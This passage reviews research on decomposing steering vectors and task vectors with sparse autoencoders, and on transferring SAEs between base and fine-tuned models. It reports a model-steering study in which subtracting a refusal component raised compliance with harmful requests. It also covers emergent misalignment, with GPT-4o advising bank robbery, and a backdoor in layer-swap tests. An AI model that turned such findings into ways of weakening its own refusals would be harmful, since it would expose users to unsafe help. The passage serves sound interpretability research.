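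How much the missing component affects an SAE depends on where the SAE stores the correction. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that people typically train SAEs on centred inputs, subtracting the average activation first. Centring a steering vector in the same way subtracts an average that the vector doesn't contain, with much the same result as above. Skipping this step for the steering vector should avoid most of the problem, because the encoder biases of an SAE trained on centred inputs have no large common component to offset.

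### Decreases disappear or turn into other latents

A steering vector contains decreases as well as increases. Mayne and colleagues ran the SAE on the positive and negative prompts themselves. Of the latents active on either set, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts. Their coefficients in the steering vector should be negative, but the SAE can only set them to zero.

This count includes latents that barely changed, so Mayne and colleagues also examined the 100 latents with the largest average change for each behaviour. Of these, between 44 (survival instinct) and 58 (corrigibility) were stronger on the negative prompts. A share near one half is unsurprising, because the researcher decides which answer counts as positive, and reversing that choice would hide the other half instead.

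As in the two-dimensional example above, a real SAE can misread a decrease in one latent as an increase in another. Latent 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. Latent 3517 is rarely active on either set. But the two latents, mentioned earlier, have a cosine of −0.82, so a vector that points away from 14004 points towards 3517, and the SAE activates 3517 when it encodes the steering vector.

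Nelson and colleagues point out that SAEs often learn nearly opposite pairs of latents. Such pairs are especially common among latents that are active on many tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They compared each latent with every other, multiplied the cosine between the two encoder rows by the cosine between the two decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the partner pointed almost exactly the opposite way. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma, and for both JumpReLU SAEs and SAEs that keep the k strongest latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a reason. For data that vary along a single line, the best non-negative SAE needs one latent if the variable is usually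 zero, and two opposite latents if it is rarely zero.

With such a pair, whether the SAE misreads a difference depends on where the two states lie. We can call the latents P and Q and ignore the biases. If P has strength 5 on the negative prompt and 2 on the positive one, the SAE encodes the difference as 3 on Q, although Q was off on both prompts. If P has strength 2 on the negative prompt and Q has strength 1 on the positive one, the SAE again encodes the difference as 3 on Q, which did turn on this time, but only to 1.

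Mayne and colleagues suggest that a steering vector may have no single correct interpretation. The corrigibility vector weakens feature 14004 when added to an activation in which that feature is active, but may instead strengthen feature 3517 when 14004 is off. If these changes affect behaviour differently, the right description of the vector would depend on the text the model is processing. They did not test this.

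### How general is the result?

The numbers come from one layer of one model and one SAE. No one appears to have published a repeat of the zero-vector comparison on another language model or another type of SAE. The steering vectors also came from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, while the SAE was trained on the base model. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for only one instruction-tuned Gemma 2, the 9-billion-parameter version. This mismatch can't explain the zero-vector result, because that test doesn't involve a language model, but it could have affected the comparison of latents on positive and negative prompts.

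No SAE with non-negative strengths can record decreases, whatever the model. The bias problem could be milder in other SAEs. Anyone about to decompose a steering vector can check for it in seconds by running a zero vector through the encoder.

### Irrelevant latents in GPT-2 XL

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* had reported signs of trouble earlier in 2024. In it, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda used SAEs to study steering vectors for GPT-2 XL, each computed from a single pair of prompts. One vector was the activations on "Anger" minus those on "Calm". The strongest latent on "Anger" was clearly about anger, and adding it alone steered the model better than the original vector did.

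Conmy and Nanda's wedding vector was harder to interpret. They made it by subtracting the activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those on "I talk about weddings constantly". They found several latents for weddings, but also strong latents for the words "about" and "constantly" and for blank spaces. A vector made only from the latents they could interpret on the positive prompt steered much worse than the original. Adding three to five latents that were active only on the negative prompt greatly improved it, but they weren't sure why.

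Mayne and colleagues suggest that the failures they found may explain the irrelevant latents in this earlier work, but those failures can't explain the space latents. Conmy and Nanda listed the latents active on the prompts, which did contain spaces. They had padded the positive prompt, which is two words shorter, with two spaces to make the lengths match. At the last position, the "wedding" vector was therefore the activation on a space minus the activation on "constantly". The original vector steered better when they removed the two space directions, so the SAE had correctly exposed a flaw in it.

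Conmy and Nanda acknowledge that the SAE was not good, because most of its latents were never active. Contrastive activation addition prompts also avoid this alignment problem, because the two versions of each question differ only in the answer letter. But even a perfect decomposition can't add information that the vector lacks.

### Does the mean represent anything?

A contrastive activation mean can be a poor summary of the pair differences it averages. One way to check is to take the cosine between each difference and the mean. Braun (2025) did this in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 250 pairs per vector. The pair differences pointed in similar directions for the behaviours that were easiest to steer but were scattered for the hardest, with some at right angles to the mean. Across all behaviours,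 steering moved about a third of the test prompts in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours and was lower where the pair differences were more closely aligned.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same relationship in six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against the strength of the added vector. Over 38 datasets and many layers, its correlation with the average cosine was between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did about as well:

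SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The denominator is the total variance of the activations within the positive prompts plus that within the negative prompts.

To see why these measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which one known direction separated the two classes and other directions added noise. The average cosine had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the mean matched the true direction, which suggests that a low average cosine is a sign of a poor match. But the simulation assumes that there is one true direction, and a real behaviour may not have one.

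Agreement also determines how much of the data a decomposition of the mean can explain. When the pair differences are all scaled to length 1, the length of their mean equals their average cosine with it. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5 with the mean, the mean is half as long as a single difference, and its direction accounts for only a quarter of each difference's squared length. No decomposition of the mean, however accurate, includes the other three quarters. The encoder's biases can also outweigh a short mean more easily.

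Low agreement doesn't always make the mean wrong, though. Each pair difference might be a behaviour component plus or minus a large component for "A versus B", with the sign depending on which letter was assigned to which answer. Individual pairs would then agree poorly with the mean, but the letter component would mostly cancel, leaving the mean close to the behaviour component. With 290 pairs, a split of 155 to 135 would leave about 7% of the letter component in the mean, which matters only if the letter component is many times larger than the behaviour component.

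When groups of pairs point in different directions, their average may match none of them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) looked for this by comparing the directions from five instruction pairs per concept and dropping those that disagreed with the majority. The vector without the outliers performed better in 67% of matched comparisons. However, a small pilot test favoured dropping pairs in only 6 of 60 model-concept combinations, so this kind of conflict may be uncommon.

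A mean can be stable even when it describes few of the individual pairs, so collecting more data will not necessarily reveal a problem. Braun found that for most behaviours the mean from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the mean from 500. The mean also depends heavily on the prompt format. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples added. Vectors from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, though they steered about equally well on average. A list of latents for one of these vectors may therefore be of little use for interpreting another vector for the same behaviour.

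High agreement also doesn't show that the mean represents a single concept, because anything that differs in the same way in every pair raises the agreement and ends up in the mean. Two extra spaces in every positive prompt would have this effect. Mayne and colleagues worry that their corrigibility vector may include features related to computing, because all the corrigibility questions are about changes to a language model. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that a vector computed from unsafe responses minus safe ones also contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed how the model behaved.

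## How can a steering vector or an in-context task vector be decomposed more faithfully?

Researchers have tried four ways to avoid the problems that arise when an SAE encodes a steering vector directly. They encode the states first and subtract afterwards, replace the encoder with a solver, adjust the coefficients until the vector has the intended effect, or train a new dictionary on steering vectors. Most of this work aims to improve steering rather than explain an existing vector. A faithful decomposition should reproduce the original vector's effect, including its failures.

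### Encoding the states before subtracting

Encode then subtract, the method that Mayne and colleagues proposed, extends to N pairs of prompts by averaging. Latent i then has the coefficient

c_i = (1/N) Σ [f_i(a₊) − f_i(a₋)]

where a₊ and a₋ are the activations on the positive and the negative prompt. Multiplying each latent's direction by its coefficient and adding the results gives a rebuilt vector, Dc. It differs from the original v only by the average SAE error on the positive prompts minus the average error on the negative prompts.

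This removes both failures that Mayne and colleagues found, because the encoder receives only ordinary activations and the coefficients can be negative. In their corrigibility example, latent 14004 would have a clearly negative coefficient, while latent 3517's would stay near zero. Each coefficient also reflects a measured change in a latent's strength, so the decomposition passes the sign check described earlier. It doesn't correct the SAE's errors on the states, though.

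Experiments are needed to show whether the rebuilt vector acts like the original. Mayne and colleagues wrote that the rebuilt vector could serve as an interpretation if someone showed that the two have the same properties, and left this for future work.

Conmy and Nanda had already run a version of this test in Google DeepMind's progress update, on the wedding vector for GPT-2 XL. They passed the activations on both prompts through the SAE and subtracted one output from the other. They kept every latent, so the rebuilt vector lacked only the SAE's error. They then added each vector at a range of strengths and measured how often the model's continuations contained wedding words and how much its loss on ordinary text rose. The rebuilt vector was notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at small and large ones.

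The latents therefore accounted for much but not all of the effect. However, this result comes from a single vector decomposed with a poor SAE. Two vectors can also produce the same number of wedding words in different ways. A stricter test would compare the model's next-token probabilities under the two vectors on each prompt, including prompts on which the original vector backfires, since a faithful copy should backfire on them too.

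### Steering methods that start from the same coefficients

Several recent steering methods begin by comparing SAE activations on two sets of text. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) describes this strategy as an SAE-based extension of contrastive activation addition. These methods often steer better than the plain mean difference, but they change the coefficients in ways that make the result a poor explanation of that difference.

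Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced FGAA in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. They compute the coefficients c from about ten examples on each side, such as declarations of love and of hatred. They drop latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens and those that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text, then keep only the largest few of the rest. To turn these into a steering vector, they use a linear map, fitted beforehand, that predicts how adding a vector will change the strengths of SAE latents. They solve for a vector that should produce the desired changes, instead of decoding the latents in the usual way.

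FGAA could keep negative coefficients, but Soo and colleagues found that these often made steering worse, so their final version uses only one to eight positive ones. For "praise", the positive latents were mostly about encouragement and admiration, while the negative ones ranged from criticism to possessive pronouns. The negative latents also depended heavily on the choice of undesired examples. This is understandable when those examples are varied, as in the "conspiracy" task, where they included a weather forecast and a complaint about a phone battery. But FGAA discards the decreases that are part of the plain mean difference, and these can help, as they did with the wedding vector.

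Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, proposed SDCV. They rank latents by the difference in average strength between the two sets, divided by the variance within the sets. They then multiply the strengths of the top k latents by a factor m, decode, add back the SAE's error and compute the mean difference from the altered activations. Since everything except the top latents passes through unchanged, the new vector is

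v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ c_i d_i

where the sum runs over the top k latents and d_i is the direction of latent i. SDCV is therefore the plain mean difference plus an amplified part of the encode-then-subtract vector. Zhao and colleagues call this denoising, but nothing is removed. The other components only become a smaller share of the total. With m between 10 and 100, the added part can easily dominate. They also tried values of k up to 50,000, which would be far too many latents for a readable explanation.

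The simplest method of this kind is a baseline in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026). It keeps the latents whose average strengths differ most between the two sets, but it sets each latent's coefficient to its average strength in the set where it is stronger, not to the difference. A latent with an average strength of 5 on the positive texts and 4 on the negative ones gets a coefficient of 5, although its coefficient in the mean difference should be 1.

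The table compares each method with the plain mean difference. Each number is an average over the tasks in a study. The measures differ between rows, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Method | Model | Measure | Plain mean | SAE-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGAA, Soo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Behaviour score × coherence score, 9 tasks | 0.220 | 0.470 |
| FGAA | Gemma 2 9B | Same | 0.273 | 0.398 |
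| SDCV, Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Rise in success rate, 6 concepts | 19 points | 26 points |
| SDCV | Gemma 2 2B | Same | 9 points | 10 points |
| Largest differences, Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Success rate, 3 tasks | 58.8% | 69.7% |
| Largest differences | Gemma 2 2B | Same | 57.9% | 59.7% |

The averages don't show how results vary by task. On the larger Gemma model, the plain mean beat FGAA in four of the nine. SDCV's advantage on Gemma 2 2B is 30 successes against 27 on 300 prompts. SDCV also has two extra settings to tune, k and m, which may account for part of its gains.

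These studies compared how well the new vector and the plain mean steer, but didn't test whether the two have the same effect. A large improvement in steering is evidence that the effects differ. The results do show that latents with large coefficients often influence the behaviour, though coefficient size is only loosely related to influence. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with random picks from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

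The labels of these latents can be an even worse guide to their effects. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) looked for latents that were among the strongest only when a prompt contained a given instruction, then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with one latent at a time. For an instruction to answer in JSON, three latents with JSON-related labels produced valid answers in 44%, 26% and 0% of cases, compared with 98% for the mean difference. For an instruction to write in lowercase, two latents with seemingly unrelated labels reached 91% and 92%, close to the mean difference's 96%.

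### Replacing the encoder with a solver

An SAE's decoder is a list of directions that one can use without the encoder. In another part of Google DeepMind's update, Lewis Smith discarded the encoder and computed each activation's coefficients with gradient pursuit, an existing algorithm for writing a vector as a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary.

To decompose a steering vector v, gradient pursuit starts with every coefficient at zero and a remainder r equal to v. It then repeats these steps:

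1. Compute the dot product of r with every direction in the dictionary, and add the latent with the largest one to the selected set.
2. Make a list g that contains the dot products of the selected latents and zeros for all others. Moving the coefficients along g reduces the squared error fastest.
3. Add g to the coefficients, multiplied by the step size that reduces the error most, (Dg · r)/‖Dg‖².
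4. Recompute the remainder, r = v − Dc, and stop once the set has reached a chosen size or r is small enough.

A non-negative version resets any negative coefficient to zero after step 3. A signed version skips this reset and, in step 1, picks the latent whose dot product has the largest absolute value.

Both versions avoid the problem with the encoder's biases because they don't use the encoder. They also handle scale correctly, since doubling v doubles every coefficient. The decomposition should leave out the decoder's constant, which cancels in any difference.

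The earlier two-dimensional example shows why the signs of the coefficients matter. For the difference (−1, 0), produced by switching off d1, the non-negative solver picks d3 = (−0.8, 0.6), the only latent with a positive dot product, and gives it a coefficient of 0.8. No remaining dot product is then positive, so the solver stops with 36% of the squared length unexplained. That is half the 72% left by the SAE's encoder, but the result still represents a decrease in d1 as an increase in d3.

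If we allow negative coefficients, the solver assigns −1 to d1 and has no error. But on (−1, 0.75), the earlier case in which both d1 and d2 changed, it picks d3 because its dot product is the largest, and wrongly attributes the whole change to d3. Restricting the solver to latents that were active in one of the states would prevent this mistake.

Nearly opposite latents cause a similar problem, because a small error in the vector can determine whether the solver returns a decrease in one or an increase in the other. For this reason, Mayne and colleagues consider negative coefficients a more fundamental challenge than the biases.

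Smith's experiments decomposed states rather than differences between them. With the same number of active latents, gradient pursuit preserved more of the language model's performance than the SAE's encoder. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the learned directions matter. For one latent that Smith examined closely, the activations from gradient pursuit and the encoder were highly correlated when the latent was strongly active, but barely correlated when it was weakly active. This is a reason for caution when decomposing differences between similar states, where many coefficients may be small.

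Smith also discusses the worry that powerful solvers, if used to learn the dictionary itself, might find features that reconstruct the activations well but that the language model doesn't use. He thought this risk was much smaller with a dictionary from an SAE, and a brief manual check showed no obvious difference in interpretability. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) later replaced the SAE with a dictionary of actual activations, adding those that a related solver, matching pursuit, approximated worst with the existing entries. Each entry is a whole state, so it includes the component common to all activations. Unless that component is removed first, decomposing a steering vector requires adding some entries and subtracting others to cancel it.

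### Adjusting the coefficients for the task

In-context task vectors have a clear measure of success, which is how well the model does the task without examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, used this measure to choose the coefficients.

They trained SAEs for Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and first tried using them to encode task vectors directly. They computed each task vector by averaging the activations at the separator between question and answer. The SAE reconstructions worked much worse than the original vectors, and for translation from English to Spanish they lost almost all of the effect. For antonyms, a single relevant latent worked nearly as well as the full reconstruction, which used around 100 latents.

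The explanation for steering vectors applies only partly to in-context task vectors. A task vector is an average of activations with nothing subtracted, so it still contains the component that the encoder's biases are calibrated for. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspected that averaging over prompts and tokens produced a vector unlike any single activation. The SAE's ordinary reconstruction error may also contribute to the poor decomposition.

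Gradient pursuit with 40 latents did not work for them without modification either. In some cases, about the first 30 latents it picked were ones that are active on a large share of all tokens, and the task-related latents came after them. (A follow-up post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, is more positive and mentions some success with gradient pursuit and its variants on simple in-context tasks.)

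They therefore developed a cleaning procedure:

1. Encode the task vector with the SAE and use the result as the starting coefficients.
2. Decode the coefficients into a vector and add it to the model's activations on prompts that contain a question but no examples.
3. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent to minimise −log p(correct answer) + λ Σ|c_i|. The penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, pushes coefficients towards zero.
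4. Keep the latents whose coefficients are still non-zero.

The procedure reduced roughly 100 latents to between 8 and 15 when it started from the SAE's encoding, but it did not work when it started from random coefficients. Kharlapenko and colleagues judged many of the remaining latents to be related to the task. A few latents that are active on many tokens also remained, and removing them hurt performance significantly. In a second model, Gemma 1 2B, 5–15 latents remained for most tasks.

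The cleaned vectors did at least as well as the originals and also worked when added at much earlier layers. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the single-word translation vector on whole sentences, the model's loss was 18.1 with the original vector and 14.7 with the cleaned one.

A direct comparison shows that the effects differ. The original vector for translation into Spanish doesn't work until about layer 17. A vector that works earlier and generalises better is a different vector, even if the original was the starting point. After step 1, nothing in the procedure keeps the coefficients close to the original vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues rated the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low.

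One of their experiments does suggest that the two vectors act on the model in related ways. They added a cleaned vector at an early layer and looked at the task vector that formed at layer 18. Of its 25 strongest latents, 15 were also among the 25 strongest in the ordinary task vector at that layer. The vector produced by gradient descent therefore seems to trigger some of the mechanisms the model normally uses, though ten of the top 25 latents differed.

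The procedure is more convincing as a way to find latents that can make the model do a task. When Kharlapenko and colleagues added single latents to prompts without examples, most tasks had one latent that greatly lowered the loss, while latents from other tasks had no effect or raised it. Translation tasks from English were an exception because they shared a general latent for translating into a foreign language. The cleaned vectors also contained latents that are active on foreign text, and these latents may specify the target language.

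Later circuit work, which traces how parts of a model influence one another, supported this picture. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found that a sparse sum of SAE latents approximates task vectors well. They also distinguished latents that make the model execute a task from latents that detect a completed task. They found that the detecting latents activate earlier in the prompt, when an example has just shown the task, and influence the executing latents through the attention and MLP modules. These links are better evidence about what the model uses than cleaning alone, because they help explain how the examples in a prompt produce the task vector.

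### Training a new dictionary on steering vectors

The remaining approach gives up the dictionary learned from states. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained small SAEs on thousands of individual differences, then used them to decompose the mean. (Others train dictionaries on the differences between two models, which raises separate questions.)

They compared biomedical answers with answers to general instructions, and unsafe responses with safe ones. For each set, they sampled 8,192 prompts with responses and collected the activations at every response token. Since the texts were not matched, they paired each positive activation with the most similar negative activation in the same batch and took the difference. They did this at two layers each in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

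Each SAE had only 16 latents, with an average of four active per input. Its decoder had no bias, so a reconstruction is just a weighted sum of the 16 directions. Hiramatsu and colleagues also skipped the usual step of subtracting the average input.

The SAE is trained on differences, so its encoder biases suit vectors that lack the component common to all activations. Feature strengths still can't be negative, but the SAE can learn a direction that represents a decrease. However, the mean difference is much shorter than the individual differences the SAE was trained on, so Hiramatsu and colleagues scaled it up to their average length before encoding it. Scaling is more reasonable here than with an ordinary SAE, because the training vectors also lack the common component.

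The rebuilt mean had a cosine of 0.94–0.97 with the original, so with the best scaling it would miss about 6–12% of the squared length. The reconstruction is good, but the test was not demanding. A dictionary trained on differences should represent their average well, because the average is what they have in common. The decomposition was also not very sparse, with 9–14 of the 16 latents active.

Hiramatsu and colleagues labeled each direction by adding it to the model while the model answered ten general instructions. A language model then compared these answers with the model's normal ones and described what had changed. Automated checks removed directions that were irrelevant to the positive texts, had effects that did not match their label, or duplicated another direction. Between two and seven of the 16 directions passed these checks in each setting, with labels such as "Medical disease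 terminology" and "Explosives-related language". So in every setting, some of the latents active in the decomposition of the mean had no accepted label.

The surviving directions had, on average, more consistent effects than the mean in seven of the eight settings. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested this by steering the model on 128 new instructions, having a language model name the main concept that steering added to each answer, and measuring how similar these concepts were to one another.

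Some of this advantage came from the filter. Random individual differences that passed the same checks also scored higher than the mean in most settings. But only 13 random differences passed in total, compared with 36 of the SAE's directions, and those that did usually scored lower than the SAE's.

The decomposition isn't unique, though. Hiramatsu and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of a set of vectors. It gave directions with similarly consistent effects but different meanings. In the unsafe contrast, the SAE tended to find harmful topics, while singular value decomposition found more about safety precautions and the law. Changing the SAE's random seed gave broadly similar concepts, but not the same list. Larger dictionaries split the mean more finely, with 33 of 128 directions surviving. It's therefore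 hard to say that any one of these lists contains the concepts that really changed.

The best causal evidence comes from removing a single component of the mean. In both models, some directions from the unsafe contrast made the model refuse requests or withhold details. If the mean contains such a component, that component should partly cancel the vector's intended effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed it and measured compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. At the earlier layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.02 without steering, 0.06 with the mean and 0.35 with the mean minus its refusal component. At the earlier layer of Llama 3.1-8B, removing the component raised the score from 0.01 to 0.08. At the later layers, removing it made little difference.

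The large effect in Qwen supports that component's label, but it doesn't validate the rest of the decomposition. Hiramatsu and colleagues report how closely the full rebuilt vector matches the original in direction, but not how it affects the model, so it could steer differently from the original despite the high cosine similarity.

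## Does a dictionary learned on one model still fit its fine-tuned version?

The simplest way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version is to run one SAE on both and subtract the latents' strengths on each token. The differences, f′ − f (the prime marks the fine-tuned model), are informative only if the SAE's directions mean the same thing in both models. This is plausible because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and researchers have tested it by moving SAEs and activations from one model to the other.

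### Moving SAEs between models

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (July 2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, using middle-layer activations on the same kind of general text. They then replaced a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse.

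| Model | SAE trained on | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, chat | Chat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | Base | 1.70 | 1.80 | 61% |
| Mistral-7B, base | Base | 1.51 | 1.63 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, base | Chat | 1.51 | 1.79 | 53% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | Chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 76% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | Base | 2.99 | 3.23 | 59% |
| Gemma 1 2B, chat | Chat | 3.13 | 3.19 | 79% |
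| Gemma 1 2B, chat | Base | 3.13 | 10.12 | Below zero |

The base SAEs for Mistral and Qwen gave about the same loss on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE. But they explained less of the variance, so the chat activations contain something that the base dictionary misses. The missing part has little effect on predicting general text, but it could matter for behaviour that such text rarely brings out. On Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, the loss was again similar with either SAE (0.46 with the chat SAE and 0.49 with the base SAE), but far above the 0.16 without an SAE.

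Transfer failed completely for Gemma, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training. The base SAEs also failed on a few activations with extremely large norms, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. These occur on less than 1% of tokens and are excluded from the table. With them included, Mistral's base SAE explains 32% of the variance in the chat model's activations, down from 61%. Kissane and colleagues largely fixed this by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with the 800 million used to train the chat SAE from scratch. This raised the figure to 65%.

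A follow-up post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also concluded that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning process, and that some of Gemma's latents may carry over even though the SAE as a whole does not. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat SAEs at six layers of Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of word by word. On the chat model, the two were nearly interchangeable at all of these layers except the deepest.

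An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model is not always more useful than one trained on the base model. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error than base SAEs but were far less useful for detecting machine-written text.

### Moving activations between models

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested compatibility without an SAE. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompt, replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the base model's, and then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers. They did this at every token, including generated ones. This creates a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the fine-tuned model's later ones. If fine-tuning had changed the coordinate system that the later layers use, the hybrid should produce gibberish.

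For five of six pairs of base and chat models, at most 10% of the hybrids' answers to harmful requests were unusable. Llama-2-7B was the exception, with 52% unusable answers. Its problems began with swaps about 30% of the way through the network.

The hybrids also tended to behave like the base model. As the swap moved deeper, the refusal rate fell from the chat model's level towards the base model's. It had fallen halfway at 31% of the network's depth for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 35% for OLMo-2-13B, 58% and 75% for two Qwen2.5 models, and 88% for Tülu-3-8B. The lower percentages are more informative, because a hybrid with a very late swap is almost entirely the base model.

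At layer 10 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, the swap lowered refusals from 97% to 28%. Adding random noise with the same magnitude as the difference between the two activations left refusals at 98%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the drop. Swapping in base activations from an unrelated text produced gibberish 97% of the time. Adding the average difference between the models as a steering vector left refusals at 94%, so the average misses the change that lowered refusals, which depends on the prompt and the token.

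Activations can be compatible and still be far apart. Halfway through Llama-2-7B, the difference between base and chat activations was about 1.2 times as long as the activation. It also pointed in much the same direction on different prompts, with a cosine of 0.86, so a large part of it was a constant offset. The biases of a base SAE are not calibrated for such an offset, so it could raise or lower many latents on every prompt, including latents unrelated to the behaviour under study.

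Some models that Sharma and Trivedi fine-tuned on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers didn't revert. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA reverted when the swap came at layers 12–20. Fully fine-tuned versions either never reverted or did so only at layers 30–31, where they mostly wrote gibberish. Fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B never reverted. A model that still refuses a harmful request has presumably extracted its meaning from the base model's activations, so these failures to revert aren't strong evidence against shared coordinates.

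A larger limitation is that the swap tests only whether fine-tuned layers can read old activations, and these layers might also read new directions that the base model never used. Sharma and Trivedi also ran the reverse test, with fine-tuned early layers followed by base layers. Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B carried over at about the same depth as in the original test. But sycophancy in Llama-2-7B never reached the chat model's rate, and a backdoor (a behaviour that only a trigger phrase sets off) in a smaller model appeared only when most layers were fine-tuned. Either the base layers couldn't read something new in the activations, or the later fine-tuned layers produce part of the behaviour themselves.

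### Ranking latents by how much they change

If one dictionary fits both models well enough, a researcher can average each latent's strength over the same texts in both models and rank the latents by the change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, after fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

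Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and came from the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. It therefore had to fit activations that both chat training and the later fine-tuning had changed. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned GPT-4o on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and compute the change in each latent's average strength.
2. Average the changes over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and keep the 1,000 latents that increased most.
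3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the 40 latents that cause the most misaligned answers.
4. For each of these, find the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten latents that then have the strongest effect.

The strongest of the ten latents had the tenth-largest increase. In the text used to train the base model, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct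 and incorrect training data, its activation rose noticeably with only 5% incorrect data, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers in their test.

A fixed dictionary suits this case because the base model had apparently already learned to represent such characters, and fine-tuning made it use that representation more. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

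The ranking also includes decreases, which an SAE can't represent if it encodes the difference directly. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents that had weakened most in the same kind of comparison. The latent that weakened most is normally most active where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, with incoherent answers also below 1%.

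However, a latent whose activation changes a lot doesn't necessarily cause the change in behaviour. The ten latents that Wang and colleagues selected ranked between 10th and 573rd by change in activation, so reading only the top few labels would have missed them all. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed a ranking that needs only the misaligned model. They collected good and bad answers to the same prompts and used gradients to estimate how much each latent pushed the model towards the bad ones. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation.

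Some latents change only because the fine-tuning data concern a particular subject. To exclude these, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a model fine-tuned on harmless data about the same subject as the baseline, instead of the original model.

The ranking also depends on the choice of texts. Wang and colleagues already had prompts that showed the misbehaviour, but an investigator looking for an unknown problem would not have them. When they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and two of the ten latents fell out of the top 1,000.

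### What a fixed dictionary leaves out

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives a common justification for this method, which is that a change in the latents must reflect a real change in the model because the SAE stays the same. That is correct, but a change in the latents doesn't show whether the model changed how it uses a direction, the direction itself, or an offset. A real change in the model may also leave every latent unchanged.

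Suppose fine-tuning adds a new direction n of length 1, with strength a, so that x′ = x + an. If n is nearly perpendicular to the encoder's rows, it may be too weak to alter any latent. Then f′ = f, and the whole change falls into the difference between the SAE's errors on the two models:

e′ − e = an

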